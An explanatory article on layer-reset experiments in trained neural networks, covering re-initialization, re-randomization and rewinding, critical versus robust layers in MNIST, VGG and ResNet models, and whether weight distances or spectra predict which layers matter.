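# Resetting layers to their initial weights to find where neural networks learn

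## What does it mean to reset a layer?

Resetting a layer of a trained neural network means replacing its weights with the values they had before training, or at some earlier point in it, while leaving every other layer as trained. The experimenter then measures how much worse the network performs. Resetting some layers ruins its performance, while resetting others has little effect. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced the method in a preprint, *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, to see what the individual layers of a deep network contribute to its predictions. The journal version (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022) has the same title.

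### Layers, weights and training

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of steps called layers. In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, the computer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and, in most designs, sets negative results to zero. The matrix entries are the layer's weights, and the weights and constants together are its parameters. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, apply one small set of weights at every position of an image.

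One network in the 2019 experiments classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. It has three layers of 256 units each and a final layer with ten outputs, one per digit. The network has about 335,000 parameters, 201,000 of them in the first layer.

Random initialization means drawing every weight at random from a fixed distribution before training. For instance, in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) drew each weight uniformly between −√k and √k, where k is one divided by the number of inputs to the layer. With 784 input pixels, the first layer's weights start between −1/28 and 1/28.

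Training then adjusts all the layers together. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are), and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and Zhang and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point during training. Test error is the share of wrong answers on examples not used in training. Random guessing among ten equally common classes gives a test error of 90%.

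Many deep networks also contain residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. If the block computes F(x), the next block receives x + F(x). A block with damaged weights therefore still passes on x unchanged, which strongly affects how these networks respond to resets.

### The procedure

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Initialize the network at random and save its weights as checkpoint 0.
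2. Train for T epochs and save a checkpoint after each one. Checkpoint T is the finished network.
3. Load checkpoint T, then overwrite the weights of a single layer d with those from an earlier checkpoint.
4. Measure the test error of the resulting hybrid, with no further training.
5. Put the trained weights of layer d back, and repeat for every layer and every checkpoint.

In symbols, let θ_d^t stand for the weights of layer d at checkpoint t, in a network of D layers. Resetting layer d to checkpoint 0 gives a network with the weights

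(θ_1^T, …, θ_{d−1}^T, θ_d^0, θ_{d+1}^T, …, θ_D^T).

Resetting a layer means returning its weights to their initial values while every other layer keeps its weights from the end of training. The effect of the reset is the test error of the resulting network minus the test error of the intact network. Other measures of performance can be compared in the same way. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi mostly used training error in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019). *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applies the method to reinforcement learning agents and measures task success instead of test error.

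Zhang and colleagues chart the results for small networks as a grid. Each row is a layer, each column is a checkpoint, and the colour of a cell gives the test error after resetting only that layer to that checkpoint. The final column shows the intact network's error, since resetting a layer to checkpoint T changes nothing. An extra row gives the error of the whole network at each checkpoint for comparison. With four layers and 100 epochs, a full grid would have 4 × 101 cells, each requiring one pass over the test set. Readers can compare layers within a column, and follow a row to see how early in training a layer's saved weights could replace its final ones without raising the error much.

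The ban on further training in step 4 distinguishes this experiment from others that use the same terms. In research on "lottery tickets" (small subnetworks that train well on their own), experimenters delete most of a network's weights, return the remaining ones to their initial values and train again, as *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) describes. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that for larger image networks, returning the remaining weights to their values from slightly after the start of training, such as iteration 500, works better. Those experiments measure how well a set of weights serves as a starting point. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues, 2023) studies re-initializing a network in the middle of training in the hope that it will generalize better. In a layer reset, no layer is trained afterwards,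 so the other layers process the reset layer's new output without adapting to it.

The definition of a layer is partly a choice. When Zhang and colleagues tested residual networks, they reset a whole residual block, with its two or three convolutions, at once. Chatterji and colleagues reset each convolution separately. They call the units they reset "modules" because some parts of a residual network run in parallel and don't fit into a single sequence of layers. Each module is one linear operation, without the nonlinear step that follows it. Grids from the two papers can therefore differ even for similar networks, since resetting a whole block may do harm even when resetting any one of its convolutions would do little.

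### Re-initialization, re-randomization and rewinding

Experimenters have used three sources for the replacement values.

Re-initialization returns a layer's weights to θ_d^0, the exact random values they had before training. These values contain no information about the training data. The experiment tests whether the trained network still performs well without any of the changes that training made to this layer.

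Re-randomization replaces a layer's weights with fresh draws from the distribution used for initialization. Like the original initial weights, the new ones contain nothing learned from data. They can still give a different result, because the other layers may have come to depend on features of the original draw that survived training. Re-randomization thus tests whether any random layer would do, or only one with the original initial weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that, across 100 six-layer digit classifiers, re-initializing the fourth layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, while re-randomizing it lowered accuracy by 87 points.

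Rewinding sets a layer's weights back to θ_d^t, their values at a checkpoint t between the start and end of training. This tests how much of the layer's training the finished network needs, or by what epoch the layer was good enough to work with the final weights of its neighbours. Terms vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues call this re-initialization to checkpoint t, while Chatterji and colleagues use "rewinding" even for a return to the initial weights.

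Re-initialization and rewinding require early checkpoints, but developers often release only a model's final weights. For that reason, Mason-Williams and colleagues could only re-randomize the layers of GPT-2 and two published image models. They both re-initialized and re-randomized the layers of Pythia-1B, a language model with public training checkpoints. Re-randomization is a poor substitute for re-initialization, since the two gave widely different results in the digit classifiers.

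### Critical and ambient layers

A layer is critical if resetting it clearly damages the network, and ambient if the damage is negligible. Zhang and colleagues used "ambient" in their 2019 preprint but changed it to "robust" in the journal version, and later authors have mostly followed them.

Neither version of the term has a numerical threshold. Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote that no universal threshold for "negligible" exists across models and tasks, but that the contrast in their results is too sharp for this to cause any ambiguity. That is true of layers whose reset reduces the network to random guessing, but less true of layers whose reset does moderate damage. Mason-Williams and colleagues class the second layer of their digit classifiers as robust to re-initialization, although resetting it lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. That drop is small compared with the 40 points lost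 by resetting the first layer, but it is hardly negligible to someone who cares about the error rate, because the intact networks misclassified only about 3% of the test images and the reset tripled that figure.

Whether a layer is ambient or critical also depends on the kind of reset. In the same experiment, the fourth layer is ambient under re-initialization but maximally critical under re-randomization.

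### The puzzle behind the method

The reset experiments grew out of an argument about why networks generalize, or do well on examples they weren't trained on. The digit classifier described above has about 335,000 parameters and learns from 60,000 images. Classical learning theory gives little reason to expect such a model to generalize, because it has enough parameters to memorize the training labels.

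Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn, and found that standard networks fitted them easily. The networks still did so when random noise replaced the images. Yet the same designs had low test error when trained on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment is evidence against one natural explanation, that the training algorithm reaches only a small and simple part of what the network could express. If the reachable functions were all simple, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels, but they fitted them almost perfectly.

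Researchers disagree about how mysterious it is that neural networks generalize. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) says that no one had found a satisfactory explanation despite a large effort. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that statisticians have worked for decades with models that generalize despite having arbitrarily many parameters, and that some newer theoretical guarantees become tighter as a network grows.

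The proposal of Zhang and colleagues was that simplicity might depend on the task. A large network trained on an easy problem might use only a few of its layers and leave the rest close to random. The reset is a direct test of this, because a layer that can return to its initial values without loss contributes no trained parameters that the network needs. They put the point in terms of a textbook bound. For a model with m parameters trained on n examples, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a penalty B(m, n), which grows with m. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the parameters can go back to their initial values while the training error rises by no more than ε. For the network after the reset, the bound becomes

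error on new data ≤ training error + ε + B((1 − ρ)m, n).

The penalty now counts only the parameters that keep their trained values. The paper acknowledges that bounds based on counting parameters are usually too loose to guarantee anything for deep networks, and that this one requires knowing which layers are ambient before seeing the data. The layers counted in ρ must also tolerate being reset together, which is a stricter requirement than tolerating it one at a time. Even if every layer above the first could be reset together, the digit classifier would still have 201,000 trained parameters, more than three for each training image. The experiment has therefore been more useful for studying how networks work than for proving that they generalize.

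### Distance from initialization

Resets require test data and many evaluations. Measuring how far each layer moved during training takes less computation. The displacement of layer d is θ_d^T − θ_d^0, the list of changes to its individual weights. Several measures can reduce this list, or the initial and final weights themselves, to a single number.

| Measure | Definition | What makes it large |
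|---|---|---|
| Normalized Euclidean distance | Square root of the sum of squared changes, divided by the square root of the number of parameters | A large typical change per weight |
| Largest single change | The greatest absolute change in any one weight | One weight that moved far |
| Operator norm | The greatest factor by which the matrix of changes can stretch an input | Changes that act together on one kind of input |
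| Cosine distance | 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), for initial weights u and trained weights v | A change in the direction of the weights as a whole |

Zhang and colleagues used the normalized Euclidean distance and the largest change in any single weight, and plotted both in grids laid out like the grid of errors. Normalizing matters because layers differ so much in size. The digit classifier's first layer has 78 times as many weights as its last, so if every weight in both layers moved by the same amount, the first layer's plain Euclidean distance would be almost nine times as large.

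The operator norm, which Chatterji and colleagues computed, depends on how the weight changes combine. Suppose the displacement of a 256 by 256 weight matrix has a fixed Euclidean length. The operator norm equals that length if the changes all respond to one input pattern, but is only a sixteenth of it if they spread evenly over all 256 independent patterns.

Cosine distance compares the directions of the initial and trained weights and ignores their size. It is 0 if training only doubled every weight, and 1 if the trained weights are at right angles to the initial ones. In *Layer rotation*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018) tracked this distance for each layer during training. The formula in the table comes from *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022).

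All of these distance measures need only two saved copies of the weights and some arithmetic. If a layer's distance is zero, resetting it changes nothing. Experiments are needed to test whether the layers that moved farthest are also the ones a network cannot do without. If they are, distance could replace resets. The drop in performance after a reset is measured on a hybrid network that nobody trained, so it takes further argument to conclude from it which layers hold what the original network learned.

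## Which layers of an image classifier can be reset without harm?

In the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, which layers could be reset without harm depended heavily on the architecture. In networks that pass data straight from one layer to the next, the lower layers (those nearest the input) were critical, while most of the upper layers could be reset to their initial weights with little harm. In residual networks, the critical parts were scattered throughout the network, with many resettable blocks between them. The pattern also changed with the network's width, the difficulty of the task and the training recipe.

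### The networks and their training

The experiments used three standard image collections. MNIST is the easiest to classify. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives an error of 99.9%.

Zhang and colleagues trained three families of networks on these images. They label fully connected networks by depth and width, not counting the final classifier, so the digit classifier described earlier is a 3 × 256 network. VGG networks, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, stack convolutional layers and end with fully connected ones. Residual networks, or ResNets, are built from the residual blocks described earlier. A ResNet's name includes its number of layers, which ranged from 18 to 152 in these experiments.

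All the networks were trained in much the same way, for 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also includes part of the previous one. The step size fell by a factor of five at epochs 30, 60 and 90. Each batch contained 128 images, or 64 for the deepest ResNets on ImageNet because memory was limited.

By default, Zhang and colleagues trained without weight decay or batch normalization because they wanted to minimize anything that explicitly pushes weights or representations to change. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so even a layer that received no useful training signal would drift away from its initial values. Resetting a layer would then undo this drift along with whatever the layer had learned. Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs so that each has a standard mean and spread over a batch of images. Omitting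 both made the experiment cleaner but somewhat reduced accuracy.

### Fully connected networks

The 3 × 256 network on MNIST gave the clearest result. Re-initializing the first layer severely damaged performance, while re-initializing the second layer, the third layer or the final classifier had little effect. Re-randomizing any one of the four reduced the network to random guessing.

The final classifier, which turns 256 numbers into ten digit scores, can do without its training because its initial weights already turned those numbers into scores, though in an arbitrary way. The layers below trained against that arbitrary mapping from the first step, so they could learn to produce numbers that it would score correctly for each digit. A fresh random draw of weights gives an unrelated mapping, which the layers below have not adapted to.

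Zhang and colleagues rejected one simple explanation for the contrast between the first layer and the rest, which is that training changes the lowest layers most. This would happen if the adjustments, which training computes from the output backwards, grew on the way down. But such growth should produce a gradual change from layer to layer, and the grid shows a sharp break after the first layer. The distances the layers had moved also didn't obviously match the damage from resetting them.

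Zhang and colleagues then varied the network's width. For each width, they re-initialized every layer except the first, one at a time, and averaged the rise in test error, repeating the experiment with five random initializations. On MNIST, every layer's training mattered in narrow networks, but the upper layers became more robust to re-initialization as the network became wider. They interpret this as an effect of spare capacity, where a wide first layer can do the necessary learning by itself while the layers above it act as random projections. A random projection multiplies its input by a random matrix. If the matrix is large enough, inputs that are far apart tend to stay far apart, so the distinctions that the first layer draws between digits can survive several untrained layers.

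The same experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a similar but weaker trend. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 because it has as many classes as MNIST and nearly as many training images, but is harder to classify. They concluded that a harder task needs trained weights in more of the layers. The comparison is reasonable, but the two datasets also differ in input size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and an MNIST image has 784, so the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network is about four times as large at the same width.

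These results also bear on the theory of extremely or infinitely wide networks, in which training moves the weights very slowly. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in some layers, but in networks of practical size, the layers behaved too differently from one another for a single description to cover the whole network.

### VGG networks

More layers were critical in the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 than in the fully connected networks on MNIST. In both, the sensitive layers were at the bottom, starting at the input, and the robust ones were at the top.

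This fits the idea that lower layers do the learning and upper layers pass it on. The result doesn't show that depth itself makes a layer ambient, because VGG layers also differ in size and type. The upper convolutional layers have many more channels than the lower ones, and the last few layers are fully connected. A wide layer high in the network might be ambient because of its position, its width or both.

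### Residual networks

ResNets were an exception to this pattern, with critical blocks at several depths. Zhang and colleagues link the positions of these blocks to the networks' architecture.

A ResNet begins with an ordinary convolutional layer, followed by several stages of residual blocks, typically four, and a final linear classifier. From one stage to the next, the image's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles. Within a stage, a block's input and output have the same shape, so a shortcut can add the input unchanged to the output. In the first block of a stage, the shapes differ, so the shortcut has to transform the input as well.

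The critical blocks were often the first in their stage. The other blocks pass on an exact copy of their input even when their weights are bad, but the first block doesn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a small network, with the sensitive part at the bottom and the robust part above, as in a VGG or fully connected network.

For the three deepest ResNets, they also report the average error after re-initializing a single block. The last column below is the difference in percentage points.

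| Task and network | Error of the full network (%) | Average error after resetting one block (%) | Average reset cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 3.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 0.68 |

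The averages leave out the first block of every stage, which tends to be critical. They also exclude the opening convolution and the final classifier, since neither is a residual block. The table therefore covers the blocks most likely to be ambient, and resetting a block picked at random from the whole network would do more harm on average.

The effect of a reset varied widely even among the remaining blocks. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average drop in accuracy was 3.80 points, with a standard deviation of 5.36 across blocks. A standard ResNet50 has 16 residual blocks, so 12 remain after leaving out four. Unless some resets improved accuracy, resetting at least one of those 12 must have lowered it by more than ten points. The drops were more uniform in the deeper ResNet152, with a standard deviation of 1.55 points on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

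The average damage from resetting a block is much smaller in deeper networks, perhaps because more blocks share the same work and each does less of it. A standard ResNet152 has 46 blocks that count toward the average, nearly four times as many as ResNet50, but the average damage fell almost sevenfold on CIFAR-10 and between five- and sixfold on ImageNet. Sharing might still account for much of the drop, because the damage may not divide evenly among blocks.

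Task difficulty mattered here too. In the smaller ResNets, such as ResNet18, many blocks that could pass their input on unchanged were ambient on CIFAR-10 but sensitive on ImageNet. For ResNet50, resetting did almost three times as much harm on average on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in image size, number of classes and amount of training data, so the experiment doesn't show which of these makes more blocks necessary.

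### Fresh random weights in residual blocks

Residual blocks also differ from other layers in how they respond to new random weights. In the fully connected network on MNIST, ambient layers could be reset to their own initial weights without harm, but not to new random ones. In the ResNets, any residual block that survived re-initialization also survived re-randomization. The final linear classifier failed with new random weights even where it tolerated its initial ones.

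Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut. If the unchanged input x is much larger than the block's own contribution F(x), replacing F with another random function of similar size changes the sum only slightly. Veit, Wilber and Belongie had already shown in 2016 that deleting or reordering some blocks in a trained ResNet reduces accuracy only slightly. A block may therefore be ambient under both kinds of reset because the shortcut carries the signal around it, even if its random weights do nothing useful. A fully connected network has no shortcuts, so the signal must pass through an ambient layer's initial weights.

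Zhang and colleagues measured this tolerance in a side experiment. They built ResNets for CIFAR-10 with separate layers between the stages to change the data's shape, so that every residual block could pass its input on unchanged. Each time the network classified an image, they picked one or more stages at random and replaced the weights of one block in each with one of four stored sets of random weights. In a network with four stages of four blocks, accuracy fell from 90.08% to 89.64% with one block replaced and to 88.24% with four. In a smaller network with two stages of four blocks, replacing one block lowered accuracy from 91.05% to 89.45%.

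The researchers tested random replacements as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The attacker finds the alteration by studying the network's responses, and random replacements make those responses less predictable. Against a weak attack, the larger network's accuracy rose from 8.45% to 69.09% with four replacements. Against a strong one, it rose only from zero to 5.60%. The researchers don't consider this a sufficient defence, and expect that an attack designed for randomized classifiers might defeat it completely.

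### Weight decay, batch normalization and other training choices

The default recipe, which left out weight decay and batch normalization, gave clear patterns but weaker classifiers. Leaving them out raised the test error by three to five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as ten on ImageNet. Most of the resets in the table raised it by much less. Resetting a ResNet152 block on ImageNet added 0.68 points on average, so the choice of recipe could affect accuracy more than the training of a typical block does.

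When Zhang and colleagues added batch normalization to VGG16, a 16-layer VGG network, none of its layers was robust to resetting any longer. They had not changed the task or the arrangement of the convolutions, so neither of these alone makes a VGG layer robust. One possible explanation is that the trained network rescales each layer's outputs using averages stored during training, which may not suit the outputs of a reset layer. If so, part of the damage would come from faulty rescaling, and the reset would overstate how much the layer had learned.

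When ResNet50 was trained with both weight decay and batch normalization, returning a layer to its weights from the end of the first epoch often did more harm than returning it to its initial weights. Returning a layer to its initial weights therefore cannot have been equally ruinous for every layer, whereas in VGG16 it was.

Later work supports the view that batch normalization leaves differences between layers in ResNets. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Exploitation of Vision Models?* (2024) compares fifty models with the ResNet-50 architecture, which normally includes batch normalization. All were trained on the same ImageNet images, and only the training method differed. The critical layers varied strongly with the method. Improved training recipes and self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, made early layers more important and left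 deeper layers underused. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training set, had the opposite effect. The study describes its results as preliminary.

The fifty models share the same architecture and data, so they give better evidence about training methods than a comparison between VGGs and ResNets could. They also limit what we can conclude from a grid for a single ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The grid shows which layers are critical in that network, but another training recipe may make different layers critical in the same architecture.

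### Do large networks use only part of their capacity?

Zhang and colleagues take their results as support for their proposal that a large network relies on only a few of its layers when the task is easy. Its effective capacity would then be smaller than its parameter count suggests. Consistent with this, the upper layers were more expendable in wider networks and less expendable on harder images.

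Zhang and colleagues described the effects of resetting layers more cautiously over time. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that resetting an ambient layer has no negative consequence and that resetting a critical one completely destroys the predictor. The abstract of a 2019 workshop version already used "robust" in place of "ambient", but still said that resetting such layers did no harm. In the 2022 journal abstract, they wrote that the layers of large networks can "morally" be divided into robust and critical ones, and that resetting a robust layer causes no "adverse decline" in performance. After a critical layer is reset, performance "essentially" drops to that of random guessing. Both the preprint and journal abstracts conclude that counting parameters or measuring the size of the weights is too coarse to explain generalization, and that an analysis of robustness has to take the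 architecture into account. The softer wording fits the ResNet results better, since resetting the average block reduces performance by a small but measurable amount.

Resetting a block may do little harm because the network doesn't use that block, or because the network spreads its computation over so many blocks that losing any one hardly matters. The errors of the intact networks help a little to distinguish these explanations. On CIFAR-10, ResNet152 was no more accurate than ResNet50, as one would expect if most of the extra blocks were idle. On ImageNet, ResNet152's error was three points lower than ResNet50's, although resetting one of its blocks did much less harm on average. The added depth apparently helped there, even though most single blocks were expendable. Resetting many blocks together is a more direct test, and in the deeper ResNets it did far more damage than resetting them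 one at a time.

The parameter-counting bound introduced earlier was an attempt to make the idea precise. It relies on the initial weights being independent of the training data. Suppose someone draws the upper layers' weights at random, fixes them, and only then uses the data to choose the first layer's weights. This person is choosing from a much smaller family of functions than someone who can adjust every layer. A bound for that family covers every function in it, however that function was found. That includes the reset network, even though its first layer was trained alongside upper layers that could change. So only the first layer's parameters need to count toward the complexity penalty.

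The guarantee from this argument covers only the reset network, not the original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that other bounds of the period also applied to a modified version of the trained network. Their formula depends on the rise in *training* error after the reset, but their grids show test error.

The paper defends so loose a bound by citing Arora and colleagues, who observed in 2018 that most of the newer alternatives were even worse than counting parameters. The saving from resetting layers helps little in the MNIST network. The first layer holds 60% of the parameters in the 3 × 256 version and would hold only 28% in a version four times as wide, so resetting the upper layers would save a larger share. But that 28% would be about 804,000 parameters, four times as many as before, for the same 60,000 images. Even if every upper layer could return to its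 initial weights without harm, the penalty would grow with width, so the bound can't explain why a wider network would generalize as well as a narrow one.

The experimenter must name the ambient layers before seeing the data, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the patterns are regular enough to predict these layers from the architecture alone. An experimenter who is unsure can make K different guesses and use the best one, which loosens the bound by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of K. The prediction is harder than they suggest. Their VGG16 lost its robust layers when they added batch normalization, and in the fifty ResNet-50 models the critical layers changed with the training method. A useful guess would have to account for the training method as well as the architecture.

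## Does distance from initialization show which layers are critical?

Distance from initialization doesn't reliably show which layers are critical. In some networks, resetting the layers that moved farther during training hurts performance more, while in others there is no obvious relation. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Zhang and colleagues computed two distance measures from the same VGG16 weights, and only one roughly tracked how much resetting each layer hurt performance.

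### Distances in the original networks

The two distances that Zhang and colleagues plotted, the normalized Euclidean distance and the largest single change, compare with reset cost as follows.

| Network and task | Measure | Relation to reset cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Both | None obvious |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Normalized Euclidean | The robust upper layers moved less |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Largest single change | None: the upper layers changed a lot but were robust |
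| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Both | Weak: critical layers moved slightly farther |
| ResNet50 with weight decay and batch normalization | Both | Unclear |

The researchers judged these relations by eye and gave no correlation coefficients. A coefficient would mean little for a network with as few layers as the MNIST classifier, because four layers can be ordered in only 24 ways. A distance unrelated to how much resetting each layer hurts performance would rank them perfectly one time in 24.

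VGG16 has more layers, but the match there could simply reflect layer position. Resetting a layer in VGG16 hurts performance less the higher the layer is, so any quantity that also decreases toward the top will appear to track the performance loss. A better test would compare layers of the same shape, or at similar heights, and check whether resetting the one that moved farther hurts performance more. ResNet50 comes closer to such a test because its critical blocks are scattered through the network, and the correlation there was weak.

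Distance did help Zhang and colleagues explain why, in the ResNet50 with weight decay and batch normalization, resetting layers to their weights after the first epoch often did more harm than resetting them to their initial weights. On CIFAR-10, a few layers were farther from their initial weights after the first epoch than at the end of training. A layer that overshoots like this can finish closer to its initial weights than to its first-epoch weights, and it must do so if the first-epoch distance is more than twice the final one. The researchers suggest that aggressive early learning causes the overshoot, and that the network rebalances its layers later, once it classifies most of the training images correctly. They are less consistent about ImageNet, writing in one appendix that the link is no longer clear there but reporting observations similar to those on CIFAR-10 in the next.

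This use of distance compares a layer with itself at different times. Ranking different layers by how far they moved is harder because they can differ in size and type.

### Robust layers that hardly change

Zhang and colleagues write in their 2022 abstract that robust layers in many cases "hardly change throughout training". That seems to conflict with the findings above, because it implies that distance should be a good guide to which layers are robust. But in the same abstract they call norm calculations too coarse for studying generalization, and in the MNIST network there was no obvious relation between how far a layer moved and how robust it was.

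The two statements conflict less if the remark describes networks like VGG16, whose robust upper layers did move less. The abstract doesn't give the number of cases that "many" covers. Also, resetting a layer that has barely moved will usually do little harm, since the reset barely changes it, but a layer that moved far isn't necessarily critical. The upper layers of VGG16 weren't critical even though they contained single weights that had moved a long way. Very small distances are therefore informative, but moderate and large ones are much less so. Most layers that an experimenter would want to rank have moderate or large distances, and two such layers can move about equally far but differ in importance.

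### An independent test on ResNet18

Chatterji and colleagues reset each convolution in a ResNet18 to its initial weights, one at a time. Most of these modules could be reset with little effect on training error, but a few could not, including the second convolution in the first block of stage 2. The researchers then looked for a property of the weights that would identify the critical modules.

The operator norm of the displacement from initialization, one candidate measure, showed no difference between critical and non-critical modules. It was a candidate because a layer might matter when its weight changes act together on one kind of input, which this norm would capture and Euclidean distance could miss.

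Chatterji and colleagues also examined the spectrum of the weights, which is the full list of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches one of a set of mutually perpendicular input patterns, and the largest is the operator norm. The researchers plotted the spectra of one critical and one non-critical module at several epochs, and the two looked similar. The plots did not show, for example, that training had given only the critical module a few very large singular values. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of operator norms because it covers only two modules.

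A third measure, the similarity between the network's internal activations before and after a reset, did differ between critical and non-critical modules. The activations stayed similar when the researchers reset a non-critical module and drifted apart when they reset a critical one, though gradually rather than abruptly. But this measure requires data and a reset network, so it can't replace the reset experiment the way a distance could.

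Chatterji and colleagues trained with weight decay, which Zhang and colleagues left out by default. The negative result for the operator norm is therefore most comparable to the last row of the table, where the original experiments were also unclear. It doesn't show that distance would fail to identify critical layers in a network trained without weight decay.

According to Chatterji and colleagues, the earlier paper found that the Euclidean norm and the largest change also fail to show which layers are critical. This fairly describes the MNIST result but is too strong for the whole paper, given the VGG16 results and the weak correlation in ResNet50.

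### Spectra of the trained weights in later work

Mason-Williams and colleagues studied the spectrum again in 2026, using many more networks. They examined a family of measures that Martin and Mahoney had derived from random matrix theory. The best known is the exponent α of a power law fitted to the squared singular values of a layer's weights. According to that theory, a well-trained layer has an α between 2 and 6, while a lower α indicates memorization and a higher α indicates too little training.

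Mason-Williams and colleagues reset the layers of their 100 digit classifiers one at a time, measuring the α of the replacement weights and the accuracy of the resulting network. Many networks stayed accurate with a layer whose α was far above 6, and others failed with a layer whose α was around 5. The range of α looked the same for critical and robust layers. Six other measures, including the spectral norm and the stable rank (roughly, the number of directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs strongly), gave the same result.

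They also tested whether an α between 2 and 6 identifies the resets that leave accuracy within 10% of the original. They scored this by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The digit classifiers scored 0.520, a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet scored 0.449, and an image transformer scored 0.686.

These tests use the spectrum of the weights put into the layer. A researcher hoping to avoid resets would want to know whether the spectrum of the *trained* layer predicts how much resetting it hurts performance. The averages that Mason-Williams and colleagues report for the digit classifiers allow a rough check.

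| Layer | Average α after training | Accuracy lost by re-initialization (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.82 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 4.21 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.19 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3.79 | 7.0 |

The critical first layer has the highest α, but it is also the only layer with 784 inputs, and the shape of a matrix affects its spectrum. The last layer has the lowest α, even though resetting it causes the second-largest drop in performance. However, it has only ten outputs, so each fit uses only ten values and the average α is very uncertain. Layers 2 to 5 make the fairest comparison because they have identical shapes. Their α values differ by less than 0.1, while the drop in performance from resetting them varies more than fourfold. Layer 2 has both the highest α and the largest drop of the four, but its α exceeds layer 5's by less than the statistical error.

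These measures all describe a layer's weights at one moment, not how far they moved, so the results are more direct evidence against using the spectrum to identify critical layers than against using distance. A limited literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that correlates each layer's distance from initialization with how much resetting it hurts performance. The evidence on that question still comes from the handful of networks studied from 2019 to 2022.

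### Why distances are hard to compare between layers

One problem is that the same distance can be a small change relative to one layer's initial weights and a large change relative to another's. Common initialization schemes give smaller weights to layers with more inputs. In a standard VGG16, each unit of the first convolution has 27 inputs and each unit of the last has 4,608. Under the uniform scheme described earlier, the typical initial weight would be about 0.11 in the first convolution and 0.0085 in the last. If training then changed a typical weight by 0.01 in both, the normalized Euclidean distances would be equal, but the change would be 9% of a typical initial weight in the first convolution and 118% in the last.

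This matters for VGG16, the one clear success in the original experiments. Its upper layers moved a smaller normalized distance than its lower layers, but they probably also started with smaller weights. They may have moved at least as far as the lower layers in proportion to their starting weights.

Layer size biases the largest single change in the other direction, because the maximum tends to be larger when there are more weights. VGG16's first convolution has 1,728 weights and its last has about 2.4 million. If the changes followed the same bell curve in both layers, the largest would be roughly 40% greater in the last. This could explain some of the large values that Zhang and colleagues saw at the top of VGG16. The two measures also respond differently to a change in a single weight. If one weight in a layer of a million moves by 1 and the rest stay the same, the largest change is 1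 and the normalized Euclidean distance is 0.001.

A further problem, known as rescaling symmetry, would remain even if all layers had the same size and the same initial scale. Take a network with two layers and no constants:

φ(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x),

where ReLU is the step that sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying the input of this step by a positive number b multiplies its output by b. Multiplying W₁ by b and dividing W₂ by b therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every x. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this fact to prove that several norms of a layer's weights can take arbitrarily large or small values in networks that compute the same function.

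The argument extends to resets. Suppose that b is 10, and apply the rescaling to both the initial and the trained weights. The first layer's distance from initialization becomes ten times as large and the second layer's becomes a tenth of what it was. Resetting the first layer now gives

(W₂ᵀ / 10) · ReLU(10 W₁⁰x) = W₂ᵀ · ReLU(W₁⁰x),

where the superscript T marks trained weights and 0 marks initial ones. This is the same function that the reset produced before the rescaling, so the reset cost is unchanged, and the same holds for the second layer. The ratio of the two distances has changed by a factor of 100. Nor is this only a trick performed on finished weights. Gradient descent without weight decay would produce exactly this pair of checkpoints if it started from the rescaled weights and used a learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) 100 times as large in the first layer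 and 100 times as small in the second. Two training runs can therefore agree on every reset cost and disagree completely about which layer moved farther.

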